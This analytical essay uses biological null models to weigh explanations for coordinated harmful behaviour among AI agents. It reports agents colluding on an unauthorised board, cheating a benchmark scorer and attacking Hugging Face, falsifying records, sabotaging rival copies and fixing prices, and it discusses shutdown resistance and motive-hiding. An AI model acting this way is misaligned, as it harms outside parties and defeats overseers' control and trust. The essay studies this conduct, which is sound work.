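# Null models for telling selection from chance in populations of AI agents

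## What do selection, drift and null model mean?

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that works on a task over many steps and acts on what it finds. Companies and researchers often run many agents side by side, many of them copies of one model. An agent population is a set of agents that act in a common setting or can affect one another.

When most agents in a population do the same harmful thing, they may do it because the behaviour serves their goals. They may also share a habit from training, face the same awkward situation, or have copied whichever agent acted first. In a small population, luck alone can make a behaviour universal. An observer who sees only the end state cannot tell these causes apart.

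Biologists have long faced the same problem. A gene variant can become common because it helps its carriers, or because its carriers left more offspring by chance. Two species can live on different islands because they compete, or because both are scattered at random. The standard tool is the null model, which generates the data one would expect if the suspected cause were absent. Ecologists and evolutionary biologists have used null models for over 80 years, according to Gotelli and Ulrich's 2012 review, *Statistical challenges in null model analysis*.

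### Null models and their errors

The usual definition of a null model comes from a 1996 book by the ecologists Nicholas Gotelli and Gary Graves. A null model generates patterns, either by randomising real data or by sampling at random from a known or assumed distribution. The researcher holds some features of the data fixed and lets others vary by chance, to produce the pattern one would expect without a particular mechanism.

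A null model test has four parts. The statistic is a number that measures the pattern of interest. The constraints are the features of the observed data that stay fixed, and the randomisation rule determines how everything else varies. The comparison shows where the observed statistic falls among its values in many randomised data sets.

In an invented example, two agents attempt the same ten tasks, and both take a forbidden shortcut on the same four. The statistic is the number of tasks on which both agents took the shortcut, which is four. The constraint is that each agent takes exactly four shortcuts. The randomisation rule assigns each agent's four shortcuts at random among the ten tasks. There are 210 ways to pick four tasks out of ten, so the agents share all four tasks in one shuffle out of 210, or about 0.5%. On average they share 1.6 tasks.

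That 0.5% is the p-value, the share of null data sets in which the statistic is at least as extreme as the observed one. It is not the probability that the agents matched by chance, because the calculation assumes that the null model is true. As Gotelli and Ulrich point out, rejecting the null hypothesis establishes the alternative only if the two cannot both be true and there is no other explanation. Often neither condition holds.

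The invented case has such an explanation. Suppose five of the ten tasks are very hard, and agents take shortcuts only on hard tasks. The researcher adds this as a constraint, so each agent's four shortcuts must fall among the five hard tasks. A complete match now occurs in one shuffle out of five, and the p-value rises from 0.5% to 20%, although the agents' behaviour hasn't changed. The difficulty of the tasks could explain the apparent coordination without any contact between the agents.

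The choice of null model also changes the result in real data. Ecologists call a table of species and sites "nested" when the species at poor sites form a subset of the species at richer ones. Gotelli and Ulrich report that most species-by-site tables look significantly nested if the null model shuffles species among sites freely. Only about 10% do when the null model preserves how many sites each species occupies and how many species each site holds.

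Researchers reject the null model when the p-value falls below a threshold, customarily 5%. In doing so, they may find an effect that is absent (a false positive, or type I error) or miss one that is present (a false negative, or type II error). The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size when that effect is present.

A lack of power is easy to overlook because the test still produces a result. In the version of the example without the hard-task constraint, two agents that share three of their four shortcuts get a p-value of 12%. Only a complete match falls below the 5% threshold, so the test would miss most cases of loose coordination. With the constraint, even a complete match gets a p-value of 20%, so the test has zero power and the result would be "no significant coordination" whatever the agents did. More tasks would increase power. Extra constraints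 generally reduce it, but relaxing them to regain power risks false positives.

### Drift and selection

A null model of a population that changes over time must imitate the effects of chance, which geneticists can describe precisely. Drift is change in the frequency of variants caused only by random sampling in a finite population. Selection is change in their frequency caused by a systematic advantage of one variant over another.

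Philosophers now disagree even about what drift is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift*. One clear proposal comes from Millstein's (2007) *7 Things You Should Believe About Drift and Selection*, which treats selection and drift as sampling processes that differ in whether heritable physical differences play a causal part in reproductive success. A bird that eats the snails it can see spares the well-hidden colour, which is selection. A cow that treads on snails regardless of their colour causes drift. Either animal can change the mix of colours in the population, so the mix alone does not show whether selection or drift changed it.

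The Moran process, introduced by the statistician Patrick Moran in 1958, is a simple model of both drift and selection in a population of constant size N. At each step, one individual reproduces, and its offspring replaces an individual picked at random. At the start, all individuals are identical except one, which carries a new variant. The carrier has relative fitness r, meaning it is r times as likely to reproduce as any other individual. If r = 1, the variant has no advantage and only drift affects its frequency. The process is then a neutral model that represents births and deaths explicitly, whereas most null models shuffle data. Without further mutation, the variant eventually either vanishes or reaches fixation, meaning it has replaced all others.

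We can derive the probability of fixation in a few lines, following the review of the process in *Fast and asymptotic computation of the fixation probability for Moran processes on graphs* (2015). Suppose i individuals carry the variant.

- The number of carriers rises by one if a carrier reproduces and a non-carrier dies. This has probability [ri / (ri + N − i)] × [(N − i) / N].
- The number falls by one if a non-carrier reproduces and a carrier dies. This has probability [(N − i) / (ri + N − i)] × [i / N].

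A fall is therefore 1/r times as likely as a rise, however many carriers there are. It follows that each additional carrier improves the chance of fixation by 1/r times as much as the carrier before it did. If the first carrier contributes x, the second contributes x/r, the third x/r², and so on. All N contributions must add up to 1, because a variant that everyone carries has reached fixation. Summing the series gives the chance for a single new carrier:

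x = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

When r = 1 all the contributions are equal, and the chance is simply 1/N.

In a population of 100, a neutral variant thus takes over with probability 1%. A variant with a 1% advantage (r = 1.01) takes over with probability of about 1.6%. It fails more than 98 times out of 100 despite being better. A variant with a 1% disadvantage still succeeds about 0.6% of the time. The effect of the same small advantage depends heavily on the size of the population:

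| Population size N | Neutral variant (r = 1) | Variant with r = 1.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10.5% | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.6% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.99% | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.99% | 99 |

Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak (2005) write in *Evolutionary Dynamics on Graphs* that drift dominates small populations, while large ones are sensitive to slight differences in fitness. Many experiments with AI agents use tens of agents rather than thousands, so they fall in the upper rows of the table.

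Uniformity is poor evidence of selection, because drift alone eventually produces it. If each of 100 agents starts with its own variant and none has an advantage, each variant has a 1% chance of taking over, and one of them is certain to do so eventually. A single takeover is also weak evidence of selection, even if someone had singled out the variant in advance. With N = 100, a takeover is only 1.6 times as likely under a 1% advantage as under pure drift. A researcher would need well over 2,000 independent populations to tell the two apart with 80% power at the 5% threshold.

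Who can replace whom also matters. Lieberman and colleagues placed individuals on a network, where offspring can replace only certain neighbours. In a chain in which each individual's offspring replaces the next one along, a variant takes over only if it arises at the head. Its chance of doing so is 1/N whatever its fitness, so selection has no effect on the outcome. In a large star-shaped network, where a central individual is linked to all the others, a variant with fitness r spreads as if its fitness were r². For r = 1.01 and N = 100, this raises the chance of fixation from 1.6% to about 2.3%. Lieberman and colleagues suggest a human parallel in a company where ideas flow only downwards from the chief executive, so only the chief executive's ideas prevail. The same should hold for a hundred agents that take all their habits from one coordinating agent. Their uniformity would result from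 the coordinator's position and would not be evidence of whether the habits are good.

Drift and selection can act at the same time. In *Null versus neutral models*, Gotelli and McGill (2006) observe that drift is probably always present. They find it more interesting to ask whether adaptive processes also occur, and whether they dominate.

### Instrumental pressure

In biology an advantage means more offspring, but the worry about AI agents usually concerns a different kind of advantage, usefulness for reaching goals. In an early statement of this worry, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include improving themselves, protecting themselves, protecting their goals from modification,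 and acquiring resources. For example, a robot that values only playing chess has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even if it has no fear or wish to live, because it can't play chess while it is off.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its general form, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chance of reaching its final goal for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom thought the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner tug of the kind people feel. Most people have good reason to fill in a tax return, for example, but no drive to do it. The term "instrumental pressure" avoids that suggestion, and means a push towards a behaviour that comes from its usefulness for reaching many different goals.

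*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines precisely what it means for an aim to be convergent, or useful for many goals. The definition uses an imagined agent whose goals are drawn at random and which always chooses what best serves them. Roughly, an aim is convergent if such an agent is more likely than not to pursue it. The random draw represents an observer's ignorance of what the agent wants. Because training does not assign goals at random, the definition gives an expectation about an unknown agent rather than a measurement of a real one.

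The thesis is weakest where it moves from "useful" to "likely to be pursued". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that an aim would help agents reach their goals from the claim that agents will in fact pursue it, and objects that many writers infer the second from the first without enough argument. An agent could find power very useful but not seize it because it cares too much about the consequences for people. Bostrom himself notes that acquiring resources may use up more than it brings in, and that an agent that arrives late among equally powerful rivals may find nothing left to acquire. Omohundro's later one-line versions, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), are explicitly conditional: if the goal is good chess and more resources help, then the system should try to get more.

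These objections don't refute the concern, but they change what counts as evidence for it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) draws the same conclusion and treats convergence as a conditional thesis to test on a real model, OLMo-3, at successive stages of its training. It measures an "instrumental rate", based on whether a judge model scores a response above a set level for resemblance to the classic drives. This rate measures how often such behaviour occurs, but doesn't show that instrumental pressure causes it. That would require evidence that fewer agents would show the behaviour if it were less useful and everything else stayed the same.

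### Three routes from usefulness to behaviour

Usefulness could shape an agent population by retention, copying or reasoning. Retention happens when training strengthens whatever earned a reward, or when developers and customers keep the agents that do well and drop the rest. Copying happens when agents see one another's work and adopt the methods that succeeded. Reasoning happens when a single agent works out that a behaviour would serve its goal and acts accordingly.

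Only retention and copying resemble natural selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the geneticist Richard Lewontin's three conditions to AI: individuals vary, later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. Hendrycks counts imitation of earlier agents, and the reuse of successful designs and training data, as ways of meeting the second condition. But imitation is selection only if success influences who gets imitated. If agents copy a neighbour at random, the result is drift, however fast the behaviour spreads.

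Hendrycks also makes a conceptual argument that competition among companies and militaries may make selection a dominant force in AI development, and that selection will favour selfish agents. Agent populations can plausibly meet Lewontin's conditions, but meeting them only makes selection possible. Whether selection outweighs drift depends on the size of the advantage, the size of the population and who copies whom, as in the Moran process.

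Reasoning needs no variation, inheritance or record of past success, so it can shape behaviour even in a population of one. Omohundro contrasted it with selection in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk. He said that evolution and economic competition can put pressure only on behaviour that competitors are currently exploiting, whereas an AI system that examines its own structure will consider every possible weakness, including those that no rival has yet found. If a hundred copies of one model each reasoned their way to the same conclusion, they would behave alike from the first step. The fixation formula would not apply to them, because the behaviour would not have spread through the population.

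Selection need not be instrumental. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes training as a process in which patterns of computation gain influence when the behaviour they cause earns reward. Such a pattern can be a rote habit, such as grabbing trash whenever it comes into view. It can also depend on a flaw in the grading. If some of the tests used to grade a coding agent contain errors, an agent that also passes the faulty tests will earn more reward than one that writes only correct code. Training then selects for passing faulty tests, which is useful in that setting and perhaps nowhere else. Hendrycks makes a related point that a product can be adopted in the market merely because it appears useful.

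Even when we know that a behaviour was selected, we may not know the motive behind it. In a simplified model of training, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* finds three kinds of motivation that could all earn the maximum reward. An agent might want the reward itself. It might want something in the distant future and perform well in training to keep its influence until then, in which case reasoning and retention both help explain the behaviour. Or it might have a patchwork of narrow habits that together earn a perfect score. Telling these motives apart requires a situation where they lead to different actions. In the essay's example, developers credibly offer a high reward for harmful behaviour. An agent that wants reward accepts, even though it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away, while an agent that wants lasting influence declines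 so that it doesn't reveal its motive.

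## What harmful coordination has been reported, and what could explain it?

Harmful coordination is joint or matching behaviour by several agents that harms people outside the group or defeats the purpose of the agents' work. Much of the public evidence for it appeared in August 2026. The AI company Anthropic described experiments in which copies of its Claude models shared a workspace or a market. OpenAI and a team of outside investigators described a real incident from July, when agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another and attacked another company. Many agents behaved alike in both cases, and more than one explanation could account for this.

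### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes thirty agents, all running on the same model, that came online together to build a computer game. Eighteen of them gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing exercise with no set subject, several agents in several runs chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program, although they could have talked and divided the work.

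Anthropic attributes this to low variance. Agents differ only in their model, the software around it and their context, so agents that share all three tend to act alike. This is a shared-context effect, meaning similarity that comes from the same model, prompt or situation and needs no contact. Such an effect would explain the branch name well, because the agents started at the same moment and had little chance to copy, and the name has no obvious advantage over others. Eighteen matches out of 30 would be extremely unlikely if each agent picked at random from a hundred names, but would be expected if a copy of the model working alone chose that name 60% of the time. Anthropic does not report the solo baseline, which is how the same agents behave on the same task without contact.

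Agents that make similar choices can do harm without any plan. In another experiment, agents with no means of coordinating submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic also placed between three and eight agents in a simulated market. All paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the sellers had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic calls both outcomes collusion. The messages clearly show collusion in the first case, but the second needs more evidence, because in the textbook version of this game, competition also leads sellers with equal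 costs to charge the same price. Distinguishing the two would require comparing the price level with a competitive benchmark, and Anthropic gives neither figure.

In the most elaborate experiment, Anthropic set three copies of one model against one another by telling each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model. Every model quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, and began to sabotage their work while protecting its own.

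The endings differed sharply between models. Anthropic counted an episode as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed to stop. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. Every model had the same set-up and 120 episodes, so neither the situation alone nor chance can explain the difference. But Mythos-class models often locked their rivals out before agreeing to stop, and Anthropic counted those episodes as truces.

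The sabotage could reflect instrumental pressure, because locking out a rival helps an agent whichever language it has to use. It could also reflect a shared habit from training, because all three agents were copies of one model with tasks of the same form. Anthropic reports no version of the experiment in which sabotage would have been useless, such as one with compatible tasks. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their goals and handed the program over to the winner, against their original instructions.

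### The July 2026 incident

The company attacked in July was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing the events for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates the abilities and behaviour of AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

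OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skill. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 898 tasks, each built around a known flaw in a real program. The agent must turn that flaw into a working attack, and success by any other route counts as failure. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, and each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 made contact through an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

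Most of the agents that made contact were stuck on tasks that nobody could solve as instructed. They had already cheated to get the secret answers that the test required, but they had read the *ExploitGym* paper and expected the scorer to check how they had got them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained. The attack therefore could not have improved any score that mattered to the agents. If usefulness drove the attack, the agents were acting on a benefit they expected but never received, which suggests reasoning or habits from earlier training rather than rewards earned during the attack.

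#### The missing comparison group

The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected nearly 1,200 of these by searching for agents that had used the message board, and had picked an earlier, overlapping set for signs of the intrusion. This was a sensible way to reconstruct the attack, and Wijk and colleagues matched 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages, with varying confidence, to an agent in the set. But the selection left out the agents that never made contact. If at least 20,000 agents ran, at most 6% of them were in contact.

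The investigators had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 66 in wider access to infrastructure or credentials. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Because these figures cover only agents that joined, they can't show whether the stated motives explain who joined. Agents that stayed out may have been just as interested in the scorer.

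The labels are also uncertain. The investigators did not have time to check them in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the transcripts, was one of the two models involved in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though all the cases the investigators saw were small tests.

OpenAI had records of the other agents, so it could make some comparisons. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that an agent's chance of taking part could rise with the difficulty of its task and with how much it reasoned. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Being stuck clearly mattered, but the figure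 doesn't show how. An agent with an impossible task has more reason to cheat, but it also works for longer and so has more time to stumble on the board.

A comparison group also has to match the group of interest. In Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents that shared a forum found 266 software flaws, while agents working independently found 21 using about a quarter as much computation. But Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only certain parts of the code, and about half of the flaws the forum group found were outside those parts. In the parts both groups searched, the two methods seemed about equally efficient.

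#### How many tasks were impossible?

Wijk and colleagues report that the creators of *ExploitGym* estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, by the blogger abstatisticalconsulting, reports that 60–70% are solvable, after asking the creators by email. This is the same estimate stated the other way round, so it adds no independent support. The estimate applies to the standard version of the test, in which the target programs' usual defences are off. With defences on, more tasks would be impossible.

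OpenAI's 22%, or 198 tasks, is the share that no model had ever answered correctly, whereas the creators' estimate implies that about 270 to 360 tasks were impossible. The scorer may explain the gap, because OpenAI's version accepted a correct answer by any route, so a task that was impossible as instructed could still count as solved. Some of the 198 may also be very hard rather than impossible. The safest reading is that between a fifth and two-fifths of the tasks were impossible or close to it, and that the agents on the board came overwhelmingly from those tasks.

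### Do rogue groups favour ambitious goals?

The agents in July were only trying to pass a test. In August 2026, Anderson, at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argued in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that later groups may be more dangerous, because rogue groups of agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the individual agents that form them. The argument has three steps.

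- **Formation.** Ambitious goals need more resources, so an agent that pursues one is more likely to get stuck alone and to seek help. Groups will therefore form disproportionately around ambitious goals.
- **Drift.** Agents in a group may occasionally acquire new goals. A more ambitious goal gives its holder more reason to influence others, so it is more likely to spread.
- **Selection.** Anything that breaks up groups, whether deliberate monitoring or accident, will spare those with the most persistent goals. The survivors will tend to be more covert, more persistent and so more ambitious.

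Geneticists would call Anderson's second step selection rather than drift, because a goal that makes its holders seek influence is more likely to spread.

Anderson concedes that the July incident gives mixed evidence. The agents mostly looked for others after getting stuck, as the first step suggests. But the group stayed focused on its modest goal, which counts against the second step. Anderson adds that nobody knows whether ambitious goals spread more readily than others after accounting for how hard their holders try to spread them. Agents also rebuilt the message board after OpenAI had erased an earlier one, which is the evidence for the third step.

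Even the favourable evidence is weak. The agents got stuck because their tasks were faulty, and passing a test is hardly an ambitious goal. Agents get stuck when a goal is too hard for their means, so a small but impossible goal can bring them together as well as a large one can. The rebuilt board is a single case, and there is no record of groups that failed to survive. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents that rebuilt it came from a model that had been in training while the earlier board existed. They may have rebuilt it out of a habit kept from training, even if no group or goal outlasted the erasure. A goal can also persist without being ambitious. Anderson's argument gives a reason to look for selection of this kind, but the incident does not show that it has happened.

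### Six explanations and their predictions

At least six explanations could account for matching harmful behaviour. They can operate together, but each leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | What makes the agents act alike | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental pressure | The behaviour is useful for many goals | It becomes rarer when it stops being useful and nothing else changes |
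| Shared-context effect | The agents have the same model, prompt or situation | It is just as common among agents that have no contact |
| Conformity | Agents do what they see most others doing | It rises with the number of others who do it, even if it is useless |
| Drift | Agents copy one another at random | Different behaviours win in repeated runs, and small groups become uniform sooner |
| Training to defer | Agents have learned to follow other agents' instructions | It follows requests more than examples, and is weaker in models without such training |
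| Human steering | People prompt or configure the agents | It starts with agents under human influence and fades when people withdraw |

#### Human steering

The best evidence on human steering comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days its agents appeared to have founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. The software behind the agents wakes them on a regular cycle, typically every four hours or more, so a human who prompts an agent at other times should make its posts less regular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, and took a ratio below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were below 0.5 and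 54.8% were above 1. None of six widely reported phenomena began with a clearly autonomous agent.

After a shutdown of about 44 hours, owners had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that accounts with irregular timing had more attentive owners.

The percentages may still overstate human influence, because an agent can post irregularly without human involvement. An agent that wakes every four hours and has a 50% chance of posting each time would score about 0.7, too high for Li's autonomous group. If the calculation treats the shutdown as an ordinary gap between posts, even an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours would score above 1. Other facts that Li reports are harder to explain without human influence. About 17,000 human accounts operated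 the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, a security flaw let people post as any agent, and four accounts produced 32% of all comments.

People can also steer agents in advance. According to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), earlier research found that Moltbook agents' behaviour depended mainly on a configuration file that sets their personality, and little on feedback from other agents. Many agents may have similar files, in which case human steering overlaps with shared context as an explanation. *Form Without Function* (2026) also links agents' behaviour to instructions that the platform supplied.

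OpenAI says that no human directed the agents' dangerous actions in the July incident, so human steering explains little about it. Human steering was central to another case that Anderson describes, in which a hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to separate Claude agents.

#### Shared context

The July agents had similar instructions and the same mistaken belief about the scorer, and about 95% of those in the attack ran on one model. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models compromise infrastructure during *ExploitGym* tasks. The rate of compromise could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. Context can therefore have a large effect, although this comparison changed several parts of it at once.

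Agents also cheat on impossible tasks when they work alone. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions and an agent could pass only by breaking the rules. Five models did so at rates from 39% to 76%. Contact between agents is not needed to explain why so many July agents looked for ways to cheat, but it might explain why they all turned to the same target.

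#### Conformity

One July agent justified continuing the attack with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". The mention of peers fits conformity, but "task impossible" describes a situation the agents shared. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July, after one agent showed that a way into Hugging Face's systems worked. Agents may have joined because others had, or they may have responded separately to this news, regardless of how many were already taking part. Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already trying to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to persuade.

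*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found little sign of conformity on Moltbook, where agents had no common task. Agents mostly kept to their own habits and adapted very little to those they talked to. But *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents shifted their posts towards patterns that attracted upvotes, and *Governance by Design* (2026) cites a 6.7% success rate on cooperative tasks, which it reads as detectable but weak coordination. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests that agents coordinate when a shared task has real consequences. The July agents had such a task, but Moltbook's agents did not. This explanation is plausible, but the two settings also differed in their models, instructions and human involvement.

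An experiment by Anthropic shows how easy it is to mistake the effect of shared information for conformity. Groups of four agents chose between two options. Facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while facts that were each known to only one agent favoured the right one. Across 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The groups may have failed because agents gave in to the majority, but an agent that voted on the facts it had, without any discussion, could make the same mistake. Comparing votes before and after discussion would help distinguish these explanations.

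#### Training to defer

OpenAI trains some models to delegate work to other agents and communicate with them. It believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from this training. In a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, the more serious forms of such communication became more common as training went on.

Some behaviour in July fits deference better than conformity. One agent paused because it recognised that the attack was unauthorised, then resumed when another agent posted a go-ahead with a deadline. Other agents risked failing their own task by accepting experiments that would give the group information. But some agents read the board and refused to take part. Only 25 in 100 joiners mentioned an assignment, which also suggests that direct orders were not the main reason for joining, if the labels are right.

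#### Drift

Drift alone poorly explains the rush to join. If agents had copied one another at random, the expected share of participants would have stayed at 20%, so the probability of reaching 90% before dying out would have been 0.2/0.9, or 22%. That is not especially low, but the speed is harder to explain. Wijk and colleagues count 533 agents on the board at that time. In a neutral Moran process of that size, a rise from 20% to 90% takes about 340 rounds on average, where a round replaces each agent's choice once on average. For the rise to finish in twelve hours, each agent would have had to copy a new choice about every two minutes.

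This calculation is rough. Agents came and went, and some may have joined only briefly. The board also had coordinators, and drift would be faster if everyone copied a few of them. Chance may therefore have had more influence on which project the agents took up first than on how many followed. With only one incident, we cannot tell whether a second run would have settled on a different target.

#### Instrumental pressure

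The strongest evidence for instrumental pressure is what the agents sought. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to pursue access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Omohundro and Bostrom expected agents with many different goals to seek resources like these. The concentration of unsolved tasks on the board is also consistent with instrumental pressure, because agents that could pass honestly had less need of such resources.

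Nearly all the agents were trying to pass the same test, so the incident is weak evidence about whether agents with different goals would converge on the same behaviour. It also doesn't isolate the effect of usefulness, because unsolved tasks changed how long the agents worked and their exposure to the board, as well as their need to cheat.

Anderson suggests that unauthorised coordination would be less worrying if it came largely from training agents to work under other agents than if models had learned it as a generally useful strategy. Developers could change that training, whereas a generally useful strategy might reappear wherever it helped. Anderson also cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs. Coordination is therefore not limited to OpenAI's models, but these tests do not yet separate the two explanations,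 because Anthropic probably trains its agents to work together in a similar way.

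## How did ecologists test for competition among island birds?

Like the investigators of the July incident, ecologists who asked why some birds never share an island could not remove a suspected cause and see what changed. As Zhang (2020) points out in *The use and limitations of null-model-based hypothesis testing*, no real archipelago exists in which bird species have stopped competing. Ecologists instead used null models to construct an imaginary one and compared real islands with it. They were still arguing in 2015 over what the comparison showed.

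### Diamond's assembly rules

In 1975 the ecologist Jared Diamond summarized more than a decade of fieldwork on the birds of New Guinea and the nearby Bismarck Archipelago, where he had data on 147 land bird species and 50 islands. He proposed seven "assembly rules" for which species can live together. Under the first two, only some of the possible combinations of related species exist in nature, and these resist new species that would turn them into a forbidden one. Under the fifth, some pairs of species never live on the same island, whatever else lives there.

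Diamond called this last pattern a checkerboard distribution, because the two species alternate across the islands like black and white squares. One of his examples was Mackinlay's cuckoo-dove and the bar-tailed cuckoo-dove. They have similar ecology and overlapping ranges, but no island in the Bismarcks has breeding populations of both. Diamond attributed this to competition for limited resources.

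Diamond's inference is strong because his birds lived in similar ways on islands scattered among one another, so neither distance nor habitat seemed to explain why they never met. Distance could have explained it if one dove lived only in the west of the archipelago and the other only in the east, and habitat could have explained it if one needed mountain forest and the other needed beaches.

### Connor and Simberloff's challenge

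In 1979 the ecologists Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff asked how many pairs of species would never share an island if each species had settled the islands independently of the others. The number could be large, because 147 species form 10,731 pairs and many species are rare. If two species each live on one randomly chosen island out of 50, there is a 98% chance that they live on different islands. A list of pairs that never share an island is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many to expect by chance.

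Connor and Simberloff wrote the data as a table with a row for each species and a column for each island. They then filled the table at random under three constraints:

- Each island keeps its observed number of species.
- Each species keeps its observed number of islands.
- Each species may go only to islands whose number of species falls within the range it actually inhabits.

The first constraint ensures that large islands still hold more species than small ones, and the second ensures that common species still occur on more islands than rare ones. Without these constraints, ecologists could mistake these ordinary differences for signs of competition.

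Many of the patterns that Diamond's rules predicted also appeared in these random tables, which seemed to involve no competition. But Gotelli recalls in *How Do Communities Come Together?* that Diamond had not published his Bismarck records in full, so nobody else could test his claim directly. Connor and Simberloff had to use other data, including records of the birds of Vanuatu.

Connor and Simberloff used a null model without claiming that birds settle at random. In *Research frontiers in null model analysis*, Gotelli (2001) stresses that a null hypothesis allows for any amount of structure, as long as it is random with respect to the mechanism under test. In *Your move*, Eichhorn (2016) compares the situation to a thrown die. Physical forces fully determine which side lands up, but the results still look like chance. Competition could likewise leave a pattern that chance could also have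 produced.

### How to shuffle a table of species

A small invented table of three species on six islands illustrates the method. A 1 means that the species breeds on that island.

| Species | Island 1 | Island 2 | Island 3 | Island 4 | Island 5 | Island 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
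| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Species A and B never meet. A common measure of such separation is the C-score, which Stone and Roberts (1990) introduced in *The checkerboard score and species distributions*. For species i and j it is

C = (Rᵢ − S)(Rⱼ − S)

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the numbers of islands that each species occupies and S is the number they share. For A and B, the score is (3 − 0)(3 − 0) = 9. This counts the ways to pick one island that has A without B and another that has B without A. In the table, each such choice forms a two-by-two square with 1s on one diagonal and 0s on the other. The manual for EcoSim, a program for null-model tests, calls this square a checkerboard unit.

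The same squares make it possible to shuffle the table without changing its totals. On islands 1 and 4, species C occupies only island 1 and species B only island 4. If they trade places, each species still has three islands and each island still has the same number of species:

| Species | Island 1 | Island 2 | Island 3 | Island 4 | Island 5 | Island 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
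| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | **1** | 1 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| C | **0** | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Species A and B now share island 1, so their C-score falls to (3 − 1)(3 − 1) = 4.

With real data, a computer makes thousands of such swaps and records the score as it goes. The resulting scores form the null distribution. This example is small enough to count every possible table, and exactly 93 have the required totals:

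| Islands shared by A and B | C-score | Number of tables |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 20 |
| 1 | 4 | 54 |
| 2 | 1 | 18 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

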